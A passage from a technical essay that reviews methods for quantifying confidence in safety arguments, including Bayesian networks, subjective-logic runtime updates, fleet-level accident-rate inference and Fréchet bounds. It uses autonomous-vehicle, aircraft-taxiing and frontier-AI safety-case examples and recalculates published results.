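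Some observations during a drive do concern the evidence itself. If the car encounters weather the tests never covered, or misses pedestrians more often than the tests predicted, the engineers should revise the design-time score. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance feed the recalculated scores back into the overall argument without distinguishing these cases from ordinary rain.

### Open-DSC and the CARLA demonstration

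Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance implemented their method in Open-DSC, a Java tool. Users can derive operating conditions from ability graphs and hazards, edit the ontology, and build the networks from the resulting causal chains. They can fill the probability tables by hand or from simulation traces. The Python library PyAgrum calculates the posteriors.

The operational part used CARLA, a driving simulator. A simulated car with a camera and lidar drove while a script changed the weather, and the network received the weather, road type and speed. A screenshot shows the resulting confidence value.

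This shows that the software can produce a score during a drive. The paper reports neither the score's accuracy nor a comparison with a simpler method. It describes the network as part of the control loop but does not report any effect on how the car drove.

An accuracy test would have to compare each score with what the detector then did. In the rain example, the obvious baseline is a constant score of 0.915, which has a mean squared error of 0.078 if it is correct on average. A score that changes with the weather, and is exactly right in both conditions, has an error of 0.067. That is only 14 per cent lower, so a convincing test would need many drives.

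### A score with a measurable target

*Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) compares a run-time score with the ground truth. The system is an unmanned aircraft that taxis along a runway in a flight simulator. A neural network estimates from camera images how far the nose wheel is from the centreline, and a controller steers accordingly. The claim is that the aircraft stays within 2 m of the centreline.

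A dynamic Bayesian network, which repeats the same set of nodes for successive moments, calculates the probability of this claim. It infers the aircraft's true position from the camera image, the neural network's estimates of position and heading, and a detector for unusual images. Arrows between moments represent the aircraft's inertia and the controller's corrections. The probability tables come from simulated taxiing, and 280 decision trees convert each image into probabilities for the true position. The network can also forecast the position about two seconds ahead without new observations.

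If the probability of being at least 2 m off the line reaches 0.3, the claim no longer counts as satisfied. The score and the aircraft's current state determine whether the command is to continue, slow down or stop. Asaadi and colleagues chose 0.3 with their industry partners to balance the danger of leaving the runway against stopping too often.

A simple cost calculation shows why a parking team shouldn't copy that number. If stopping always prevents the harm, it is worthwhile whenever

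probability of harm × cost of harm > cost of stopping

A threshold of 0.3 treats a 2 m deviation as about 3.3 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, which is plausible on a wide runway. If hitting a pedestrian is 10,000 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, the threshold for a collision is 0.0001. The probability of a collision also depends on whether anyone is in the way, so ODD sufficiency alone can't determine when to brake.

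The simulator records the aircraft's true position, so Asaadi and colleagues could count correct and incorrect verdicts. They compared their network with the neural network's own position estimate:

| Training and test conditions | Estimator | Safe positions recognised | Deviations recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on afternoons, tested at 07:30 in clear weather | Neural network | 85% | 95% |
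| | Bayesian network | 100% | 100% |
| Trained in clear weather, tested at 11:45 in clear weather | Neural network | 100% | 20% |
| | Bayesian network | 98% | 80% |
| Trained in clear weather, tested at 12:15 under cloud | Neural network | 100% | 1% |
| | Bayesian network | 80% | 99% |

Asaadi and colleagues built their model from about 37,000 image samples. Under cloud, the neural network's estimate missed almost every deviation. The Bayesian network caught nearly all of them but also flagged a fifth of the safe positions. Part of the advantage may come from the decision trees, which amount to a second image-based estimate of position, so the comparison doesn't show how much the Bayesian structure contributes.

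A companion paper, *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, measures confidence in the neural network alone, using the probability distribution of its error. The system needs a separate measure because an aircraft with accurate position estimates can still drift off the line, and a parking car with a good detector can still hit someone if it brakes too late.

### Learning from a fleet

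Entering "rain" in a network updates belief about present conditions but does not change the probability tables. Data from driving can improve those tables, and *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)* (Popov, 2025) presents a method for doing this. The method separates how often a vehicle drives in each operating condition from how likely an accident is per mile in that condition.

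If rain increases to 30 per cent of the time, the average sufficiency in the earlier example falls from 0.915 to 0.845, even though the detector is no worse in rain than before. Someone who sees only the overall score can't tell whether the detector has deteriorated or rain has become more common.

In Popov's method, a Dirichlet distribution represents the mix of conditions, and a Beta distribution represents the accident rate in each one. The method estimates a vehicle's mix from that vehicle's mileage, and the accident rates from the whole fleet, which accumulates evidence much faster. The vehicle's expected accident rate is the average of these rates, weighted by its share of miles in each condition.

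Popov illustrates this with five vehicles, five conditions and invented data. Each vehicle drives 100 miles. Vehicle 1 drives 7 of those miles in the most dangerous condition, and vehicle 3 drives 45. In one version no vehicle has an accident, and in the other vehicle 3 has two. The following averages are expected accidents per 1,000 miles, recalculated from Popov's inputs. Every vehicle starts at 2.29.

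| Vehicle | No accidents, own data | No accidents, fleet data | Two accidents, own data | Two accidents, fleet data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.15 | 1.89 | 2.15 | 2.19 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 2.57 | 4.03 | 3.43 |

Vehicle 3's expected accident rate rises even after 100 miles without an accident, because the data from those miles show that it often drives in dangerous conditions. The estimate for Vehicle 1 takes into account another vehicle's accidents, which Vehicle 1's own data would never have shown. A manufacturer could use such results to warn or stop particular vehicles instead of recalling the whole fleet.

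Popov looked for real data to test the method, but the accident databases of the United States, Britain and Germany lacked the necessary detail. The method assumes that vehicles identify their operating condition correctly and that accident rates in different conditions are independent. A fault shared across conditions would violate the second assumption. In Popov's calculations, positive correlation between the rates widens the distribution of the overall rate, so assuming independence can understate the risk of a very high overall rate.

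### Penalising violations at once

Accidents are too rare, and too serious, to be the only source of feedback. The UL 4600 standard therefore uses safety performance indicators. Each one is tied to a claim in the safety case and compares a measurement with a threshold. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt. Lagging indicators count outcomes such as crashes, while leading indicators, such as the number of low-confidence classifications, can give a warning before they happen.

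*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) uses a leading indicator to update a claim about a traffic-cone detector. In design-time tests, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106. In subjective logic, these counts give a belief of 0.9558, a disbelief of 0.0434 and an uncertainty of 0.0008. Herd and colleagues then add some uncertainty to reflect doubts about the dataset.

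During a simulated drive, a monitor checks each frame for cones within a set distance. If the detector misses at least half of them, the frame counts as a violation. After every ten frames, the software computes an opinion about the indicator from the number of violations and uses it to update the opinion about the claim in two steps. It first adds the new evidence to the old, as a Bayesian update of a Beta distribution would. It then moves part of the belief in the claim to disbelief, in proportion to the disbelief in the indicator.

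Herd and colleagues depart from Bayesian updating on purpose. They want a violation to trigger action promptly, while a run of frames without violations should raise confidence only slowly. With 2,440 test results behind the claim, ten more observations hardly affect a Bayesian estimate. The table starts from the original counts, without the added uncertainty, and assumes that the share of belief moved equals the disbelief in the indicator:

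| Violations in 10 frames | Belief after adding the counts | Belief after the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.956 | 0.956 |
| 1 | 0.956 | 0.876 |
| 4 | 0.954 | 0.636 |
| 10 | 0.952 | 0.159 |

In the published simulations, the rule lowers belief after violations, and belief then slowly recovers. But the rule's output is no longer a summary of the evidence, so it works better as an alarm than as a degree of belief. In the row with one violation, the penalty has the same effect as reclassifying about 195 earlier detections as misses, and restoring the original belief would take about 440 windows without violations. The more test evidence the team collected before release, the more of it a single violation cancels. If every window contained one violation, belief would fall to about 0.41 after ten windows, even though 90 per cent of the frames met the threshold. Uncertainty would stay close to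 zero throughout, so the opinion would look like firm evidence against the claim.

The choice of indicator can also make confidence too high. A frame counts as a success even if the detector misses four of ten cones, so confidence could rise in a detector that finds only 60 per cent of cones. A frame with no cones in range also counts as a success. Under the same rule, confidence in a parking car's pedestrian detector would rise as the car drove through an empty car park, even though frames without pedestrians should add no evidence.

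The ordinary Bayesian update is slow because it assumes a constant failure rate, under which ten frames can't outweigh thousands of tests. A Bayesian network can respond promptly, still using Bayes' theorem, if it includes a node for a sudden fault such as dirt on the lens. Suppose such a fault has a prior probability of 0.001, and violations occur in 1 per cent of frames without it and 60 per cent with it (invented values). If frames are independent once the lens's condition is known, four violations in ten frames raise the probability of a fault to 0.98. The design-time evidence about a clean lens stays intact, and the probable fault is a specific reason to stop the car. However, the engineers must think of the fault in advance, whereas the penalty used by Herd and colleagues applies whatever the cause.

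Herd and colleagues also see their method as compatible with a Bayesian one. They suggest combining it with Denney and Pai's 2024 work, which updates probabilities from operational counts and uses them to recalculate the risk for the whole system. To avoid constant switching between responses, Herd and colleagues propose acting only when a fall in confidence lasts for a set period. That would suit a decision to retrain the detector but not emergency braking, which can't be delayed.

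Both kinds of update require a way to tell when the detector has missed something. In the simulation, the software has a list of every cone's position. A real car has no such list of pedestrians, so its monitor would need a second sensor or people to label the recordings afterwards. With a second sensor, the monitor would still record a success if both the detector and that sensor missed a pedestrian.

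## Shared evidence and misleading results

Suppose the people who label images for the parking system follow a guide that excludes anyone more than half hidden by a car. The detector then learns from the training labels to ignore such people, and it passes its tests because the test labels leave them out too. The images may still cover every pair of weather and light conditions, and the detector may give much the same output in every dropout pass. All three confidence networks can therefore produce high values, even though one bad instruction has undermined the data, model and test solutions. A shared simulator can cause the same problem if, for example, it draws fog too thinly in both the training and the test images.

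### How a shared cause changes the result

Suppose the labelling guide is sound with probability 0.9. Each of the three solutions is good enough with probability 0.98 if the guide is sound and 0.68 if it isn't (all these values are invented). Each solution then has an overall probability of 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.68 = 0.95. If the guide is the only thing they share, the probability that all three are good enough is

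0.9 × 0.98³ + 0.1 × 0.68³ ≈ 0.879

Multiplying the three solutions' values of 0.95 together gives 0.857, which is slightly too low. The claim needs all three solutions, and their shared guide makes them more likely to succeed or fail together, so assuming independence is cautious here.

Shared evidence is dangerous when either of two supports would be enough on its own, as with the camera and lidar in fog. If each support holds with probability 0.95, the probability that both fail is 0.0025 if they are independent, but 0.0106 if both depend on the guide.

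Shared causes are easy to miss because a safety argument usually puts each item of evidence on its own branch. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of test equipment that was found to be out of calibration after a team had issued its safety case. Every test that used the equipment was in doubt, but nothing in the argument connected those tests. The researchers propose tagging each item of evidence with its author, approver, approval time and equipment, so that software can look for overlaps.

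The demonstration argument, for a train control system, has 58 claims and 42 items of evidence. The software flagged that one approver had accepted a 29-page report within three hours and had also approved almost all the verification reports. Doubting all of this person's approvals reduced confidence in the top claim by about 68 per cent. A parking team could tag its evidence by labelling team, simulator version and original recordings.

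### When more support lowers confidence

Engineers sometimes support a claim with two separate arguments, or "legs", in the hope that one will hold if the other is flawed. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, used a Bayesian network to study this idea for the claim that a safety system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. One leg is a series of tests without a failure, and the other is a formal verification that the system matches its specification.

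The specification may be wrong, which would undermine the verification, and the oracle that judges the test outputs may be wrong too. The network has an arrow from specification to oracle because people who work from wrong requirements are more likely to accept wrong outputs.

If the two legs of the argument were independent and each left a doubt of 10 per cent, together they would leave 1 per cent. Littlewood and Wright are sceptical of such claims. In an example they consider reasonably plausible, adding the second leg reduces the remaining doubt to a third.

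They also found that a completely successful second leg can reduce confidence. Their model cautiously assumes that any system passes verification against a wrong specification. In the model's simplest version, a system with any fault fails verification against a correct specification. The table applies these two rules to 1,000 imaginary projects, using invented numbers. It also assumes that a wrong specification always produces an oracle that accepts everything, while a correct one always produces an oracle that exposes every system that misses the target.

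| Specification | System | Projects | Pass tests | Pass tests and verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | No faults | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Correct | Minor faults, meets target | 810 | 810 | 0 |
| Correct | Misses target | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Meets target | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong | Misses target | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| **Total** | | 1,000 | 955 | 145 |
| **Share that meets target** | | 90.5% | 94.8% | 65.5% |

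Passing the tests raises confidence from 90.5 to 94.8 per cent, but passing verification as well lowers it to 65.5 per cent. Faultless systems are rare in this example, so passing verification more likely means that the specification is wrong. The probability of a wrong specification rises from about 10 to 69 per cent.

This result depends largely on the cautious assumption. If fewer than about 5 per cent of projects with a wrong specification passed verification, the second leg would raise confidence. Littlewood and Wright leave open whether the effect occurs when real experts judge real systems.

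A parking team could face a similar problem. If its detector finds all 5,000 pedestrians in the test set, near-copies of the test images in the training data may be a more likely explanation than a perfect detector. A network in which better test results always raise confidence would not account for this.

### Graydon and Holloway's altered examples

Problems other than dependence can also make a network go wrong. In a 2016 study for NASA, Graydon and Holloway examined twelve proposals for quantifying confidence. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or a relative of it, and one used weighted averages. They tried to reproduce each published example, then altered it to describe a situation that should produce a very different answer. They kept the original weights and combining rules where possible, so that nobody could blame an implausible result on misuse of the method.

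They found implausible results for nine of the twelve. Two of the others had no worked example that they could reproduce. They reproduced Hobbs and Lloyd's example but found it unsuitable for alteration, so the lack of a counterexample is only weak evidence for that method.

Three of the nine use Bayesian networks. One is the aircraft network of Denney, Pai and Habli, in which a failing air-pressure probe lowered confidence too little. When the original network was rebuilt, it gave an 87 per cent probability that confidence in the main claim was high or very high. Setting confidence in the probe almost to zero lowered that probability only to 34.5 per cent.

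Another counterexample concerns the method of the SERENE project, which models the safety of a system from how often it fails and how severe its failures are. Graydon and Holloway invented two systems with four types of failure each:

| Frequency | Severity in the safer system | Severity in the more dangerous system |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁹ | 10 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁵ | 10³ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 10³ | 10⁵ |
| 10⁻³ | 10 | 10⁹ |
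| **Total risk (frequency × severity)** | about 1 | about 1,000,000 |

The printed total for the safer system is 10, but its four products add up to about 1. The network has separate nodes for frequency and severity and does not record which frequency belongs to which severity. Because both systems have the same four frequencies and the same four severities, the network gives them identical results. A car that often scrapes walls and almost never hits a person would get the same result as one that often hits people and almost never scrapes walls.

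The last counterexample is a network by Zhao, Zhang, Lu and Zeng (2012) for the claim that a system is safe because its engineers have eliminated the hazards. In the original example, 85 per cent confidence that the hazard list is complete leads to 89.5 per cent confidence in safety. Raising confidence in the list to 99.9 per cent changes the result to 90.0 per cent. Lowering it to 0.1 per cent still gives 86.4 per cent, even though the engineers would then be almost certain that they had overlooked hazards.

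A single probability table causes this. Even in its worst row, where the hazard list is incomplete, the premises have a 0.8 probability of being adequate. The published results also follow only if one input is 0.20, although it is listed as 0.85. With the listed value, distrust of the hazard list would reduce confidence in safety to 75 per cent, which is still far too high.

### The lack of validation

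Most proposals offered only a single sensible-looking example, which can't show that a method is reliable. Graydon and Holloway found two attempts at empirical evidence, neither of which involved a Bayesian network. One was a survey of 21 safety experts who had seen a presentation of a method. Thirteen agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, but nobody had measured its accuracy.

In the other study, Cyra and Górski asked 31 master's students to judge short arguments on a five-level scale. The method's answers differed from the students' by 0.66 to 1.10 levels, about as much as the students' own answers differed when they judged the same argument twice. This is encouraging, but the students' answers had also been used to calibrate the method, and nobody knows whether they were right.

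Graydon and Holloway suggested three better tests. Different people who apply a method to the same argument should get similar results. Different but acceptable arguments for the same system should also give similar results. Over a long enough record, systems rated with higher confidence should have fewer accidents.

*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) still described empirical evidence for quantitative methods as lacking. Newer proposals continue to rely on illustrations. Herd and colleagues, for instance, show how their subjective-logic result responds to full, partial and no confidence in the inputs, which tests how the formulas behave but not whether the inputs are accurate. Asaadi and colleagues did compare their score for a taxiing aircraft with the truth, but they were predicting a position that a simulator records. It is much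 harder to observe whether a test report is good enough for its claim.

### Bounds that don't assume independence

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) offer a simpler calculation in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*. In Assurance 2.0, reviewers first check that an argument is logically sound and deal with possible reasons to doubt it. They assign probabilities to its claims only after these steps, then combine them, usually without a Bayesian network.

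Some of the formulas are Fréchet bounds, which hold however the claims depend on each other. For claims with confidences c₁ to cₙ,

max(0, c₁ + … + cₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all are true) ≤ the smallest of c₁, …, cₙ

The lower bound applies when no two claims fail together, so that their doubts add up. The upper bound applies when every failure coincides with a failure of the weakest claim. Here are the results for claims at 0.95, next to those for the shared labelling guide:

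| Number of claims | Lower bound | Independent | Shared guide | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.857 | 0.879 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.358 | 0.601 | 0.95 |

The bounds are narrow enough to be useful for three claims, and nobody has to estimate how the claims are related. With twenty claims, the bounds hardly restrict the answer. If each claim has a doubt of 0.05, the doubts add up to 1, so in the worst case at least one claim is always false.

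The network needs three estimates about the guide, and its results are wrong if it leaves out another shared cause. But it gives a single figure for twenty claims and can be updated with new findings. If an audit shows that the guide is faulty, the probability that all three solutions are good enough drops from 0.879 to 0.31. The bounds don't include the guide, so an assessor would have to lower each 0.95 by hand before recalculating them. The bounds also don't correct for 0.95s that were too high from the start.

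*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett and colleagues, 2025) applied the earlier formulas of Assurance 2.0 to an argument about cyber misuse. The argument supports the claim that a dangerous AI function goes out of service within a week, which depends on three steps: detecting new attacks, revising the safety case and taking the system offline. Confidence in these steps was 0.48, 0.81 and 0.56 respectively. The product is 0.22 and the lower bound is 0. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the product is exact here because the later estimates already assume that the earlier steps succeeded.

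They no longer recommend either the product or the lower bound for general use, because both give very low values at the top of a large argument, almost regardless of what the argument contains. The assessor now chooses a formula according to how the claims support the conclusion. For three claims with confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, their examples give:

| Relation between the claims | Confidence in the conclusion |
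|---|---|
| All needed, dependence unknown (lower bound) | 0.55 |
| All needed, independent | 0.612 |
| Each builds on the one before | 0.761 |
| Each covers a separate, equal part of the problem | 0.85 |
| All address the same doubts | 0.90 |
| Independent checks that address different doubts | 0.997 |

(The third row also uses estimates of how much each claim depends on the earlier ones.) The choice of row therefore matters more than any plausible error in the three inputs. A parking team that treated three checks of the same labels as independent would reduce its doubt from 10 per cent to 0.3 per cent without good reason.

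### Does the simpler method avoid the counterexamples?

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that it does, and repeat this in a revised version of the report (2026). Most of the counterexamples contain a claim that no reviewer would accept, such as that a hazard list is complete when nobody trusts it. In Assurance 2.0, reviewers would reject the argument before anyone calculated a number.

Their formula also handles the hazard list better. It treats the list's completeness as a condition of the argument and multiplies confidence in the hazard claims by confidence that the list is complete, so 90 per cent and 85 per cent give 76.5 per cent. With only 0.1 per cent confidence in the list, the result would be 0.09 per cent.

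The defence is weaker for claims that cover separate parts of a problem, where the formula is a weighted average. If nineteen equally important parts have a confidence of 0.95 and one has 0.05, the average is 0.905. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that their formulas are not very sensitive to one weak claim among many, and rely on the logical check to catch it. The same check would protect the aircraft network, since a reviewer who knew about the faulty probe would stop there. But it catches only the obvious cases, because one reviewer might accept a claim held with 0.6 confidence and another might reject it.

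Graydon and Holloway also showed that some results change when engineers merely divide a hazard into smaller ones. Two parts with confidence 0.95 and 0.50 average 0.725, but splitting the first into ten parts at 0.95 raises the average to 0.909. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, since arguments usually divide in natural places and confidence in each smaller part would change as well. Their own weights are a better answer, because the average stays at 0.725 if the ten new parts share the original part's weight.

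An average also does not give the probability that all identified hazards are under control, which a safety argument may need. If each of twenty hazards is independently under control with probability 0.95, the average is 0.95, but the probability that all of them are under control is only 0.358.

### What practitioners say

Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had worked on assurance cases for real systems. All 19 used review by colleagues or independent experts to gain confidence, 12 looked for reasons why a claim might be false, and 9 used checklists. Only two had applied a quantitative method to a real system. Thirteen viewed such methods negatively and one viewed them positively.

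Some participants doubted that the methods produce trustworthy results, and worried that managers would trust a number simply because it was a number. Others thought that a safety case contains too much detail to compress into a few figures, or that experts can't reliably turn their knowledge into numerical inputs. One participant imagined telling a regulator that the team was 86 per cent confident that the system wouldn't harm anyone, and then having to prove that figure. Ten had trouble interpreting the results, and might not know, for instance, whether 0.82 or 0.87 is enough to release a system.

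Eleven of the thirteen critics knew about quantitative methods but had never used one on a real system. Of the two participants who had, one gave no clear opinion and the other was positive, finding a Bayesian method useful because experts find it easier to correct a provisional figure than to produce one from nothing. The interviewers recruited through their own professional contacts, so the proportions may not hold for the whole profession.

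The participants did not object to assessing confidence itself. Seventeen said it had helped their projects, and sixteen thought it should be mandatory or at least recommended. Judging by Diemert and Weber's later estimates, the effort of filling in hundreds of inputs was also an obstacle.

### The case for calculating anyway

Words can mislead as well as numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion, where people interpreted a "fair chance" of success differently. They also cite the Challenger disaster, in which managers relied on calculated risks while engineers had serious concerns about how the seals would behave in the cold. They conclude that numbers are useful for comparing arguments, finding weak evidence and deciding where to spend effort, as long as reviewers have already accepted the argument on other grounds. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI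 safety cases* likewise attaches little significance to the absolute values and uses them only for comparison.

Bloomfield and Rushby's own Bayesian network is a good test of this position. It is based on Littlewood and Wright's and represents a specification, an oracle, a system and its tests. They took its probabilities "from the air" and used it to explore what would make testing more informative. In their results, an incorrect system has a 33 per cent chance of passing the tests. This falls to 13 per cent if the team first makes sure that the specification is testable, which makes a correct oracle more likely.

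These results don't follow from the printed tables. The tables give an incorrect system a 30 per cent chance of passing when the oracle is faulty, but the published figures require about 86 per cent. That is 30/35, so someone may have entered 30 for a pass and 5 for a failure, which the software rescaled to add up to 1. With the printed 30 per cent, an incorrect system has a 14 per cent chance of passing overall, or 8 per cent if the specification is testable.

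The first published figure is therefore more than twice the correct value, yet it looks plausible. The advice to check that the specification is testable still holds after the correction, because the check removes almost half of the wrong passes. Readers can find the error by repeating the calculation from the published tables.
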